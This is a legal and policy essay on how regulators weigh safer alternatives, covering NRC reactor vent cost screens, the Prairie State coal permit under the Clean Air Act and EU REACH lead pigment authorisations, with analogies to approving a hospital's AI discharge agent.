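To decide whether a change is worthwhile, NRC analysts estimate how much radiation exposure it would avoid and assign a dollar value to the avoided exposure. They measure a population's total exposure in person-rem. One person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or half a rem to each of two people. The calculation has the following steps.

1. Estimate how often a severe accident would happen and what dose the surrounding population would receive.
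2. Estimate how far the change would reduce the frequency or the dose.
3. Multiply the avoided dose per accident by the frequency and by the years the plant has left to run.
4. Convert the result into money and compare it with the cost of the change.

The NRC valued a person-rem at $2,000 from 1995 and later raised the figure to $5,200. The other figures in the next table are invented. They are for the same filtered vent at two identical reactors, one near a city and one in a rural area with a tenth of the population.

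| | Reactor near a city | Rural reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Severe releases | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| Dose avoided per release (person-rem) | 8,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Expected dose avoided over 20 years (person-rem) | 1,600 | 160 |
| Value at $2,000 per person-rem | $3.2 million | $0.32 million |
| Value at $5,200 per person-rem | $8.3 million | $0.83 million |
| Cost of the vent | $5 million | $5 million |

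Near the city, the vent's benefits exceed its cost at the newer price but not at the older one. In the rural area, they fall short at both prices. A full analysis would also count property damage, doses to workers, clean-up and the cost of replacement power, and would discount future benefits. Even without these, the table shows why the court did not want one answer for every site.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of accident frequency. If severe releases were ten times as frequent as assumed, the rural reactor would have the same benefits as the city reactor in the table, and the vent would pass at the newer price. In 1983 the NRC refused to turn its safety goals into binding numerical limits, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify them with enough confidence. A cost screen relies on the same kind of estimate, so a narrow failure is only weak evidence against a design.

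The screen is also hard to pass when the original design is already very safe. Westinghouse estimated that internal faults during operation would damage the core of its AP1000 reactor about 2.4 times in ten million years. If each such accident did $50 billion of harm, a device that removed all of this risk would be worth $12,000 a year, or $720,000 over 60 years before discounting, so a $5 million vent would fail the screen. When the NRC certified the design in 2006, it found that none of the candidate changes was worth its cost. The comparison still gives a designer a reason to reduce the risk early, and if the risk estimate is right, a screen that rejects every addition to a very safe design is working as intended.

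### How far the search must go

In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), objectors wanted the regulator to consider energy conservation as an alternative to a nuclear plant. The Supreme Court said that NEPA does not require an agency to cover "every alternative device and thought conceivable". Conservation could mean almost any measure that reduces demand for electricity, but a filtered vent is one piece of equipment, and the NRC had already studied such systems and assessed their costs. The Court also stopped judges from adding procedures that the Act does not contain. Becker did not think this helped the NRC, because the Act itself requires agencies to study alternatives.

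In 2023 Congress narrowed the range of alternatives an agency must study by adding the Act's tests of feasibility and purpose. Equipment like Limerick's would probably still qualify. A device that other countries have installed is technically feasible, and one that the owner can afford is economically feasible even if it costs more than its benefits are worth. In the table, the vent near the city costs $5 million and brings $3.2 million of benefits at the older price. The agency would have to study that vent but could then reject it.

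The Supreme Court's 2025 railway decision, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, limited how closely courts may review an agency's study. Under that decision, as quoted in FindLaw's *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, courts should not "micromanage" an agency's choices about the depth and breadth of a study if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Courts still ask whether the agency has addressed feasible alternatives, so the NRC would probably lose the Limerick case again today, because it had refused to look at the equipment at all. But it could now satisfy a court with a much shorter analysis. *Seven County* also frees agencies from studying the effects of separate projects outside their authority, but the NRC could not rely on that here, because radiation from a reactor it has licensed is at the centre of its authority.

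### Settling the question for all plants

*Beyond Nuclear*, decided by the federal appeals court in Washington on 21 July 2026, shows how the NRC can lawfully do part of what it attempted in 1985. Nuclear plants receive licences for up to 40 years and can renew them for up to 20 years at a time. For renewals the NRC uses a general environmental statement, which it revised in 2024. The statement lists 80 issues and settles 59 of them for all plants. One of the 59 is the environmental impact of severe accidents, which the NRC rated "small". Two environmental groups, Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club, objected that the NRC had not properly considered ageing equipment or the effect of climate change on storms and floods.

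The court upheld the rating because the NRC's 1996 estimate of accident risk left a wide margin. The agency had deliberately set that estimate high and had still judged the risk small. Data from the renewal applications it had processed since then put the risk, on average, about 120 times lower. The groups did not dispute this margin or estimate how much ageing or climate change might reduce it. Even a fivefold increase would have left the average risk below a twentieth of the 1996 figure, so the agency did not need a precise answer on either factor. But an average can hide a plant with a much thinner margin, and the reasoning in *Limerick* concerned such a plant.

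The court also accepted a general rule on design alternatives. A plant renewing its licence must analyse ways to mitigate severe accidents only if it has never completed such an analysis. The judges relied on a 2016 decision about Limerick itself, which had approved the same policy because the first analysis was so extensive. The NRC had finally studied the equipment there in 1989, and the study also served for renewed licences that run into the 2040s. One thorough comparison can therefore be relied on for more than half a century, although prices, technology and the surrounding population change in that time.

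Three safeguards made this easier to accept. An applicant must disclose any new and significant information it knows of. The NRC plans to revisit the general statement every ten years. And a participant in a licensing case can ask for a waiver of a general finding by submitting a sworn statement of the special circumstances that make the finding unsuitable for that plant, though the participant bears the burden of proof.

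*Beyond Nuclear* and *Limerick* can be reconciled by the difference in the evidence the NRC had. In 1985 it tried to settle the question before gathering the evidence. By 2024 its case-by-case work had produced nearly three decades of data from individual plants, which supported a general answer, and it explained its reasoning on severe accidents in an appendix of more than 100 pages. The court also repeated that an agency may use its safety rules to support an environmental analysis but not to replace one. That limit came from a 2012 decision about leaks from spent fuel pools, in which the NRC had cited its inspection programme instead of making a forecast.

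### The NRC's new environmental rules

The NRC is now trying to reduce the number of alternatives it has to study. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 24 April adopted a general environmental statement for new reactors. According to the National Law Review, the statement settles the issue of severe accidents for all projects that meet its assumptions but leaves alternative sites, energy sources and system designs to be reviewed project by project.

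The NRC made a broader proposal in July. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026) explain in *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* that in most cases the only alternative left would be no action, because the NRC has no authority over a plant's location, for example, or whether the electricity should come from another source. This is partly reasonable, since a regulator gains less from studying an alternative it cannot act on. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in a press release that concentrating on impacts the agency can address would make reviews "more timely and predictable" (NRC, 2026). The proposal's reasoning conflicts with Storm King, where the court held that a regulator could not ignore an alternative just because it lacked the power to order it.

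The reasoning also doesn't cover the kind of equipment at issue in Limerick. The NRC's proposal, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, limits reviews to effects that the agency can address, for example "by denying or conditioning a license". A filtered vent reduces radiation, and the NRC could require one as a condition of a licence, which gives it a third option besides approving the plant as proposed or refusing it.

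The proposal would still require someone to consider such equipment when a manufacturer asks the NRC to certify a standard reactor design, which can happen before anyone applies to build it. The NRC would exclude the certification from further environmental review only if no design change for severe accidents is worth its cost. This is a sensible time to make the comparison, because changing a drawing costs less than rebuilding a plant. Existing plants would get less scrutiny. The Attorneys General (2026) of 14 states, joined by Harris County, Texas, objected that a new exclusion for licence renewals would end the analysis of severe accidents and of ways to mitigate them. They also quoted the NRC's admission that the proposal would sacrifice useful information and reduce public confidence.

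K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) suggests that *Beyond Nuclear* appears to endorse several principles behind the proposal. The decision certainly supports wide agency discretion over how deeply to study an issue. But it gives much weaker support to a rule under which nobody studies design alternatives, because the judges were reviewing a long analysis with a large margin, and they noted that plants without an earlier study of alternatives still had to do one.

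The proposal was still pending when senators introduced a permitting bill on 30 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Reform Would Reshape NEPA Review*, the bill would have agencies consider only no action and alternatives that meet the project sponsor's goals. This would give the applicant even more influence over the comparison. Objectors will also have less time to make their case. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* describes hearing rules, published by the NRC in November, that will usually put even the most complex contested cases on an 18-month schedule with strict deadlines. The Limerick hearings took 95 days and produced 20,000 pages of transcript.

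### One review for a class of AI models, or one for each deployment

NEPA concerns the environment and would not govern a hospital's discharge software. But an AI approval body that sees the same model in hundreds of applications would face the same choice as the NRC, whether to consider alternative designs once for all applications or separately for each. The reactor cases suggest when each approach is appropriate.

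Some alternatives are the same wherever the model runs. The developer could train it on different data, for instance, or make it flag uncertain outputs. The approval body can examine these alternatives once, when it approves the model, much as the NRC examines equipment when it certifies a reactor design. Changes are also easiest to make then. A hospital usually cannot retrain the model, so asking each hospital about training data would waste time.

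The value of confirmation by a clinician, by contrast, depends on the patients. In the original example it avoids 25 serious errors per 100,000 cases for an extra $300,000. Suppose that it avoids 75 errors at a hospital for frail elderly people, but only five at a day-surgery unit. Each avoided error then costs $4,000 at the hospital and $60,000 at the unit. If the approval body is willing to pay up to $20,000 to avoid a serious error, it should require confirmation at the hospital but not at the unit, so a single answer for the whole class would be wrong for one of them. If it is willing to pay $100,000, confirmation is worthwhile at both, and one decision can cover the whole class. The approval body can therefore decide for a whole class of differing deployments if the result is the same across the range it expects, including the unusual ones.

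The size of the margin matters for the same reason. The NRC could treat ageing and climate change imprecisely because its estimate was 120 times smaller than a figure it already considered small. The hospital's system makes 40 errors against a limit of 50, so an increase of just over a quarter would put it above the limit. A somewhat older group of patients, or a change in how doctors write their notes, might cause that increase, so an approval body could not reasonably assume that local differences will not matter.

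A general finding would also need evidence that does not exist when a new kind of system first appears. The NRC's general findings rest on decades of separate plant reviews. An AI approval body could follow the same order by examining the first deployments one by one, publishing the error rates with and without each safeguard, and writing a general rule once the results agree. If it announced without those reviews that any model that passes its safety test needs no comparison with alternatives, it would repeat the mistake of the 1985 policy statement. A general finding should also expire sooner than the NRC's. Ten years between reviews may suit reactors, which change slowly, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. A finding about one version should cover the next only if the developer shows that nothing relevant has changed.

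Deliberate misuse would be hard to settle in either way. Like sabotage at Limerick, it depends on what people decide to do, so past error rates are of little use in predicting it. Under the majority's approach, an approval body could leave misuse out of the comparison if it explained why the risk can't be estimated and no objector proved that it can. Scirica's approach suits AI better, because a reviewer can often compare two designs without knowing how likely an attack is. If one version lets an outsider change discharge decisions and another does not, the second is safer however likely an attack is. The probability matters only for deciding how much to spend on the safer version.

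A waiver would probably protect patients less than it protects people who live near a reactor. Someone who asks the NRC for one can point to public facts, such as the size of the nearby population. A hospital's special circumstances, including its error rates and the number of clinicians on duty at night, are mostly in its own records, and a patients' group could not swear to figures it has never seen. For AI, protection would have to come mainly from the applicant's duty to disclose new information, and the approval body would need the power to check what the applicant discloses.

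## The Prairie State coal permit: when an alternative is a different project

The Limerick objectors wanted an extra device on an otherwise unchanged reactor, while objectors to Prairie State, a coal-fired power station in southern Illinois, wanted the owner to burn cleaner coal. The station was to stand beside a mine that would supply all its fuel, and the cleaner coal would have had to come from more than a thousand miles away. American air pollution law required the permit body to insist on the best available means of control and listed clean fuels as one such means. The permit body still refused to consider the cleaner coal, saying that a power station without its own mine would be a different project, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2007.

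### The best available control technology

Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a large new source of pollution in an area that meets national air standards. The permit must hold the plant to the "best available control technology" for each regulated pollutant. The U.S. Code defines this as an emission limit based on the "maximum degree of reduction" that the permit body finds achievable for the plant, case by case, after considering energy, environmental and economic impacts. The listed ways to achieve the reduction include production processes, fuel cleaning, clean fuels and innovative ways of burning fuel. This duty is substantive because the permit body must base the limit on the best option, not just discuss it.

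The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends a five-step "top-down" method, which it also applied to greenhouse gases in training slides for permit writers (EPA, 2015).

1. List all available control technologies.
2. Strike out those that are technically infeasible.
3. Rank the rest by how much pollution they remove.
4. Starting from the top, examine each option's costs and side effects, and reject it only if these justify doing so.
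5. Set the emission limit by the most effective option that is left.

The order puts the burden of proof on the applicant. A company that accepts the top option needs no cost analysis, but one that wants a weaker option must show what is wrong with the stronger one. The Supreme Court enforced this in *Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation v. EPA* (2004). Alaska had let a zinc mine fit a generator with a control that removed about 30 per cent of its nitrogen oxides, although another would have removed 90 per cent. The state said the better control would hurt the mine's competitiveness, but the mine had declined to supply the financial data. The Court held that the EPA could stop construction because nothing in the record supported the state's conclusion.

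The fourth step usually depends on the cost per ton of pollution removed. The figures below are invented and describe a plant that would emit 100,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year without controls. A scrubber washes sulphur dioxide out of the exhaust gas.

| Option | Tons still emitted | Annual cost | Average cost per ton removed | Cost per extra ton removed, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
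| Basic scrubber | 10,000 | $45 million | $500 | – |
| Advanced scrubber | 2,000 | $60 million | $612 | $1,875 |
| Advanced scrubber and low-sulphur coal | 750 | $160 million | $1,612 | $80,000 |

Low-sulphur coal ranks first in the third step. Its average cost looks affordable, but each extra ton it removes costs $80,000, so a permit writer could well reject it in the fourth step and choose the advanced scrubber. At Prairie State, the permit body left low-sulphur coal off the list in the first step, so it never reached the later steps.

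### Coal from the mine next door

Peabody, a coal-mining company, owned the Prairie State Generating Company, which planned a 1,500-megawatt power station. The coal at the site was high in sulphur. The Illinois environmental agency, which issued permits for such plants on the EPA's behalf, approved the station in 2005. The Sierra Club and other groups appealed to the Environmental Appeals Board, the EPA's tribunal for permit disputes, arguing that the state should have treated low-sulphur coal as a pollution control technology.

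The Board rejected the appeal in August 2006. It relied on a principle the EPA had applied since at least 1988, when opponents of a New Jersey waste incinerator wanted the waste burned in existing power stations instead. Under this principle, permit conditions control the source the applicant has proposed and do not redefine it. In *Prairie State* the Board turned the principle into a test. The permit body starts with the applicant's own account of the project's purpose and basic design. It then takes a hard look at each part of the design to decide which parts are inherent in that purpose for reasons unrelated to air permits. It leaves those parts alone, but it must consider changing any other part if the change would cut emissions without disrupting the applicant's basic business purpose. The Board held that using the adjoining mine was inherent in this project.

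In *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2007), Judge Richard Posner upheld the Board's decision. He reasoned that if "clean fuels" had no limit, the objectors could demand a nuclear plant, since uranium would count as clean, or wind turbines, or a dam on the nearby Kaskaskia River. Applying for a permit would become "a Sisyphean labor", because there would always be one more option to consider. The Sierra Club did not want to go that far, but it proposed no limit of its own.

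Posner also recognized that if any redesign were enough to exclude an option, the words "clean fuels" would mean nothing, because nearly every change of fuel requires some change to the plant. He imagined a plant that had contracted to buy high-sulphur coal from a distant mine. Switching that plant to cleaner coal would be a control technology, provided it took no more adjustment than such a switch always takes. Prairie State was different because it would have to give up a half-mile conveyor belt from the mine and build a rail spur and equipment for unloading trains. Posner conceded that the line between control and redesign was not obvious, and he left the EPA to draw it, within reason.

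The distinction is hard to defend on engineering grounds. Two plants burning identical coal in identical boilers would face different reviews because one gets its coal by conveyor belt and the other through a supply contract. A rail spur is also a small part of a multibillion-dollar power station. The real difference at Prairie State was commercial, since Peabody wanted to use its own coal. The Board's test can catch an applicant who invents a purpose to avoid pollution controls, and Posner noted that the EPA made an exception for plants deliberately designed to defeat them. But the test does not catch a genuine business plan that causes more pollution, as Peabody's did by using coal with more sulphur.

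### How firmly later decisions hold the line

Permit bodies must justify any claim that an option would redefine the project. In 2009 the Board sent back a permit for a heating plant at Northern Michigan University because the state had not justified its failure to consider cleaner fuels. The same year it sent back the permit for Desert Rock, a coal-fired station planned on Navajo land in New Mexico. The EPA's regional office had refused to consider turning the coal into gas before burning it, without adequately explaining why this would make the station a different project. An applicant's existing equipment can also weaken the claim that an option would redefine the project. In a 1989 case, a Minnesota iron-ore plant wanted to burn petroleum coke, and the EPA required consideration of natural gas, which the plant was already burning.

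But a good explanation usually succeeds. In *Helping Hand Tools v. EPA* (2016), a California lumber company wanted to generate power from its own wood waste. Objectors proposed solar power and more natural gas. The federal appeals court in San Francisco adopted the Board's test and held that the EPA did not have to consider either alternative, because the project's purpose was to use the waste.

Posner's decision relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). E&E News' *Chevron's demise buoyed a Sierra Club win in Detroit smog case* reported that the change may have helped environmental groups, at least marginally, to overturn an EPA decision. The federal appeals court in Washington has held that *Loper Bright* applies to rules made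 under the Clean Air Act. *Does Loper Bright Apply to the Clean Air Act* calls this a mistake, because the Act has its own provision on judicial review. That argument concerns rules, though, and Prairie State was a dispute over a single permit.

A court that reconsidered the question would probably keep the basic limit that the permit body cannot use this requirement to order a fundamental redesign. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court cited Posner's decision for that limit and based it on the statute, which refers to control technology for the "proposed facility". *Loper Bright* also left earlier rulings based on *Chevron* in place as precedents.

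The exact line between an alternative and a different project is less secure. The Environmental Law Institute's *A Bonanza of Decisions That Will Change Environmental Practice* explains that Congress may still give an agency discretion, which courts must respect within its limits. The Clean Air Act gives this discretion by letting the permit body determine case by case what is "achievable for such facility". But the Act does not specify what the facility is. If a judge decides that "facility" means a coal-fired power station, with or without a mine, the permit body must again consider low-sulphur coal and may decide only whether it costs too much.

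Recent disputes have concerned other parts of the method. The Fifth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld a permit for a gas export terminal at Port Arthur. Objectors had pointed to stricter limits in the permit for a similar, unbuilt terminal. Beveridge & Diamond's *A Fifth Circuit Case on BACT Reflects Trend in Citizen Opposition* (2025) explains that the judges followed the Texas Supreme Court's answer to a question they had sent it. Under that answer, a control counts as available once experience or research has shown that it works, and another company's promise to achieve a limit is not enough. The requirement also has no effect on a company that never applies for a permit. NAACP (2026) alleges that the AI company xAI ran 27 gas turbines for a data centre near Memphis without a permit, and so avoided any decision on the best available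 control.

In May 2026, the EPA proposed a change that could make the redefinition limit more important. *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* would let a company build the non-emitting parts of a plant before it has its permit. The more of the site a company has already laid out, the more disruptive any alternative will look, and the easier it will be to call a feature inherent.

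### Alternatives raised in public comments

An option rejected as a control technology can still enter the review through the public hearing required by section 165(a)(2) of the Clean Air Act. At the hearing, people may comment on the plant's effect on the air, on control technology and on "alternatives" to the plant, which may be different projects or no project.

In *Prairie State*, some objectors argued under this section that the state should have asked whether anyone needed the plant. The Board held that a permit body must consider and answer relevant comments, including a proposal not to build. The body may study alternatives itself but does not have to. It should give a detailed proposal a detailed reply, but it can answer a general complaint briefly. The Board did not require a full study of the need for electricity, which would have been a large undertaking.

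Calling something a "different project" therefore has large practical effects. If low-sulphur coal is a control, the permit body must identify it unprompted, and the permit must reflect it unless the applicant justifies rejecting it. If it is an alternative to the plant, somebody outside has to propose it and do most of the work to support it, and the permit body can still approve the plant if it gives its reasons. The permit body's duty in the second case resembles the one that US courts impose on agencies generally when someone proposes a serious alternative.

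### Purposes written to fit one design

Critics of the redefinition limit mainly object that it rewards clever drafting. Coal from elsewhere qualifies if the purpose is "to supply electricity at a competitive price", but only the applicant's design fits if the purpose is "to generate electricity from the adjoining mine". The National Environmental Policy Act has the same weakness, since agencies need to study only alternatives that serve the proposal's purpose. Courts have dealt with the problem more often under that Act.

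*Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991) concerned a cargo airline that had decided to move its hub from Fort Wayne, Indiana, to Toledo, Ohio. The Federal Aviation Administration, which had to approve the airport's expansion, studied only approval and no action in depth. Clarence Thomas, then an appeals judge in Washington, wrote that an agency may not define its objective so narrowly that only one option can meet it, which would make the study a formality, or so broadly that the study never ends. It should consider the applicant's goals and what Congress wanted. The court accepted the agency's stated goal of helping to launch a cargo hub in Toledo, which airports in other cities could not serve. Judge James Buckley dissented in part because the agency had accepted the airline's reasons for rejecting other cities without testing them. His objection is persuasive, since the majority's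 rule against narrow objectives does little if an agency may build the applicant's preferred location into the goal.

*Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997) was stricter. The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek and build a reservoir to supply itself and a neighbouring water district. The Army Corps, whose permit the city needed, considered only single sources large enough for both. The appeals court that later decided *Prairie State* held this unlawful, because the purpose was to supply two groups of customers and the Corps had never considered whether two smaller sources could do it. The court warned that an agency could otherwise "contrive a purpose so slender" that it ruled out competing alternatives.

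*Simmons* suggests checking whether the stated purpose describes a result, such as supplying water to Marion, or a means of reaching it, such as building a single reservoir. This does not always settle the matter, because the reviewer may have to decide whose purposes count. To a city, Peabody's mine is a means of getting electricity, but to Peabody, selling the coal was a result in itself. In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Bureau of Land Management* (2010), a case about a landfill planned near a national park, the appeals court in San Francisco rejected a statement of purpose that consisted mostly of the developer's private goals, because the agency has public goals of its own. The Supreme Court's 2025 railway decision requires judges to defer more to agencies on such studies, so objectors may now find these arguments harder to win.

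### Three changes to an AI agent

Suppose an approval body had to require the "best available safeguard" for AI systems and applied the Board's test. The hospital's discharge system is an AI agent that reads the records, decides who can go home, writes the discharge order and books the transport itself. A reviewer might consider three changes. A second AI model could monitor the agent and hold back doubtful discharges until the morning. A clinician could confirm every discharge. Or the hospital could replace the agent with a system that only answers clinicians' questions about a patient and leaves every decision and all the paperwork to them. The figures for the first and last changes are invented, like the earlier ones.

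| Design | Serious errors per 100,000 cases | Cost per case | Cost per further error avoided, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 40 | $2.00 | – |
| Agent with monitor | 28 | $2.50 | $4,167 |
| Agent with confirmation | 15 | $5.00 | $19,231 |
| Question-answering system | 12 | $20.00 | $500,000 |

The monitor is plainly a control, like a scrubber, because the agent does the same job and the monitor catches some of what goes wrong. Patients whose discharges it holds back stay a night longer, but the hospital could hardly claim that its purpose included releasing doubtful cases.

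Requiring a person to confirm the agent's actions is normally a control too. If a clinician needs 20 minutes to handle a discharge by hand but only two to confirm the agent's work, the hospital still saves nine-tenths of the time it wanted to save. Many agents already have a setting that makes them pause for approval, so requiring confirmation takes no more adjustment than such a safeguard always does. Posner set the same condition for treating a switch of fuel as a control.

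The question-answering system is arguably a different product. It may run on the same model, and the developer could create it just by removing the agent's access to the ordering and booking systems. By Posner's measure, the amount of rebuilding, this would be a smaller change than adding a monitor, but the hospital would lose nearly everything it wanted the agent for. Because changing one line of software can turn one product into another, the reviewer has to judge software by its purpose rather than by the amount of engineering work.

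The classification depends on how the hospital defines its purpose. If the purpose is "to help clinicians make better discharge decisions", the question-answering system serves it well and belongs on the list. If it is "to discharge patients at night, when no clinician is available", even confirmation is excluded, because nobody is there to confirm, and only the monitor is certain to remain. The hospital could therefore avoid confirmation by choosing the narrower purpose, even though confirmation's cost of $19,231 per error would have been within a $20,000 limit.

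A reviewer should therefore check whether the night-time purpose is real. Under the Board's test, the hospital would need reasons independent of the safety review. Staff rotas and plans from before the application would be good evidence, much stronger than a purpose that first appears in the application. The reviewer could also follow *Simmons* and ask what result the hospital wants. If it wants free beds by eight in the morning, the agent could prepare discharges overnight and a clinician could confirm them at seven. If the agent will also work during the day, when clinicians are present, the shortage at night is no reason to leave out daytime confirmation.

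Even if the reviewer considered the question-answering system, it would fail the cost test, at $500,000 for each further error avoided. But a reviewer who excluded it as a different product would not calculate that figure, and would miss cases where it is low. If patients at another hospital were so frail that the system avoided 100 times as many errors, each error avoided would cost $5,000. A patients' group could still propose the system in its comments. Under a rule like section 165(a)(2), the reviewer would have to respond to the proposal, but could leave the group to find the error rates.

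## Lead pigments in the European Union: approval only if no suitable alternative exists

At Prairie State, the owner's business plan excluded cleaner coal, so nobody had to decide whether it was worth its cost. European Union law on dangerous chemicals makes it harder for applicants to rule out alternatives in this way. For some substances, a company gets approval only if it shows that no suitable alternative exists, and the approval body must refuse if more than negligible doubt remains. The US environmental statute in the Limerick case only required the regulator to study the safer equipment. In 2016 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved two lead pigments although other companies said they had already replaced them. Two courts found the approval unlawful, and in 2022 the Commission refused the same application.

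### Two routes to an authorisation

REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, includes a list of "substances of very high concern", such as chemicals that cause cancer. After a listed substance's "sunset date", companies may sell or use it only with an authorisation from the Commission. Each authorisation covers particular uses and comes up for review after a set number of years.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021) sets out the two routes to authorisation in Article 60. On the first, a threshold review, the Commission must grant the authorisation if the applicant adequately controls the risk. For some substances, scientists cannot determine a safe level of exposure. These substances, and any others whose risk the applicant does not adequately control, can qualify only under the second route, in Article 60(4). It requires that the benefits to society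 and the economy outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative substance or technology exists, so even very large benefits do not justify using a dangerous substance that the company could replace.

The applicant submits a safety report and an analysis of alternatives, which covers their risks, technical and economic feasibility, and any relevant research. The European Chemicals Agency then holds a public consultation, in which anyone, including a competitor who sells an alternative, can propose one. Two of the agency's committees give opinions, one on the risks and the other on the economics and the alternatives. A committee of member states votes on the Commission's draft decision, and the Commission makes the final decision.

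To be suitable, an alternative must reduce the overall risk and be technically and economically feasible. According to the European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts in the pigments case, added that the alternative must be available in the EU in realistic quantities, so one that works only in a laboratory does not count. The court also said that if an alternative is generally available but the applicant cannot use it, the Commission may still grant the authorisation, provided that the applicant submits a substitution plan with a timetable for switching. Without this requirement, a company that had never invested in switching could keep its authorisation indefinitely by saying it was not ready.

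### Pigments that other companies had replaced

Lead sulfochromate yellow and lead chromate molybdate sulfate red are bright, durable pigments for products such as steel bridges, cranes, warning signs and yellow road markings. Both can cause cancer and damage human reproduction. The EU listed them in 2012 with a sunset date of 21 May 2015. In November 2013 the pigment company DCC Maastricht applied to keep selling them for six uses, including mixing industrial paint and marking roads.

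According to Sérafin's French case note, *Une interprétation stricte des conditions nécessaires à l'octroi d'une autorisation*, DCC's analysis compared the pigments with other substances and concluded that none had equivalent technical properties. The environmental law group ClientEarth objected in its *Request for Internal Review of Commission Decision C(2016)5644* (2016) that DCC had never stated the minimum performance each use required. The analysis showed how the alternatives differed from the lead pigments, but not why the differences mattered. For example, if a lead pigment kept its colour outdoors for ten years and a substitute for eight (invented figures), the difference would not matter to an owner who repaints a crane every six years.

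Others contradicted DCC. One participant in the consultation said that, under certain conditions, alternatives were available on the EU market for all six uses. Two member states and Norway told the member states' committee that nobody in their countries used these pigments for yellow road markings. One of the two member states had banned that use 20 years earlier. The agency's economic committee still accepted that there was no suitable alternative. The member states voted 23 to three for approval, with two abstentions.

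The European Commission authorised all six uses in September 2016. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.9.2016 granting an authorisation* (2016) acknowledged "difficulties in fully ascertaining the lack of technically feasible alternatives", which the Commission tried to address through conditions. It shortened the review period from the recommended twelve years to seven for four of the uses, and from seven years to four for the two that included road marking. It capped annual sales at 2,100 tonnes of the yellow pigment and 900 tonnes of the red. Paint makers and other users had to report by June 2017 on whether alternatives would suit them, and DCC then had to describe the authorised uses more precisely. In the meantime, users could choose a lead pigment only where nothing else would give the performance they needed.

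ClientEarth called this "a blindfolded authorisation", because the Commission would collect the evidence on alternatives after it had approved the pigments. Sweden, which had voted against the approval, sued in November 2016.

### How much doubt the courts allowed

The General Court annulled the authorisation in *Sweden v Commission* on 7 March 2019. It held that the applicant must show that no suitable alternative is available, but the Commission must also investigate for itself. As Sérafin explains, the court said the Commission cannot act like an arbitrator and decide only on the evidence the participants bring. When outsiders or member states contradict the applicant's analysis, the Commission must examine the question more thoroughly. In its extra inquiries, the Commission had mostly asked DCC for more information, and the answers had not clarified which uses lacked an alternative.

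Judge Hays had made the same point in the Storm King case, but there the regulator could approve the plant once it had filled the gaps in the evidence. The General Court held that under REACH, if "there remain uncertainties" about the lack of alternatives after the investigation, the applicant has not met its burden of proof and cannot receive an authorisation.

The Commission appealed. It accepted that the burden of proof lay with the applicant, but argued that the General Court had set an impossible standard, since every scientific assessment leaves some uncertainty. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected this argument on 25 February 2021 because the General Court had not required absolute certainty. The Commission may approve a use if only "negligible" doubts remain after it has examined the question in detail and checked enough reliable information. It may not rely on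 an assumption that the evidence has neither confirmed nor refuted. The Court did not say how much doubt is negligible, so the Commission keeps some discretion. But the pigments were not a borderline case, because the Commission had recorded its own doubts in the decision.

The Commission also argued that it had not really been in doubt. It knew that alternatives were on the market, but it had decided that an acceptable one must involve no loss of performance, and none met that standard. The Court replied that such a standard would be unlawful, because it appears nowhere in REACH and would prevent much of the replacement the regulation is meant to bring about. This part of the judgment is probably the most useful for other fields, because almost any safer design is slower, more expensive or less convenient in some respect. An applicant allowed to insist on equal performance in every respect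 can therefore nearly always show that no alternative exists.

The conditions did not make the authorisation lawful either. The Commission described it as a partial approval, limited to cases where only the lead pigments were suitable. The Court answered that this was not a real limit, because it repeated the legal test and left each paint maker to apply it. Reports due in 2017 also could not support a decision taken in 2016.

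### From annulment to refusal

Under REACH, a company that applies at least 18 months before the sunset date may continue selling the substance until the Commission decides. The General Court's annulment of the authorisation would therefore have made DCC's application pending again and let it sell the pigments without the tonnage caps, as the Court of Justice pointed out. The General Court had wrongly assumed that annulment would stop the sales. The Court of Justice kept the 2016 decision in force until the Commission took a new one.

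DCC did not apply to renew the two uses that included road marking, and their authorisation ended in May 2019. The European Commission refused the other four on 17 March 2022. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.3.2022 refusing an authorisation* (2022) gave two main reasons for doubting that there were no alternatives. Other paint producers and their customers had said in detailed submissions that they already used substitutes for the same purposes, and companies in some member states had managed without the lead pigments for decades. DCC had not properly explained either point. The Commission found "major uncertainties" that DCC's data could not resolve, and that was enough to refuse without weighing the benefits, even though the Commission did not find that every use had a suitable alternative.

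The litigation took the pigments off the market more than eight years after the application, and only about two months before the authorisation for the four uses would have expired in May 2022 unless DCC renewed it. It had a larger effect on later applicants, but ClientEarth complained in *Lead Chromate case and SEAC* (2021) that the Commission had begun to ask for substitution plans while resisting other changes the judgments required.

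### One application for many uses

The next major case was about how precisely an applicant must describe the uses it wants authorised. Manufacturers use chromium trioxide to coat metal, but it can cause cancer and genetic mutations. In 2015 the German company Lanxess applied to have six broad uses authorised. One was surface treatment across "various industry sectors", including architecture, cars and general engineering. The European Parliament objected in 2019. The Commission granted most of the application in December 2020, and the Parliament sued.

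On 20 April 2023, in *Parliament v Commission*, the Court of Justice annulled the authorisation for three of the uses and part of a fourth. According to MRF (2023), a Danish series of environmental case reports, the Court again accepted that every scientific assessment involves some uncertainty. But it found the information on risks and alternatives inadequate, and held that the Commission had not properly checked whether the application met the legal requirements.

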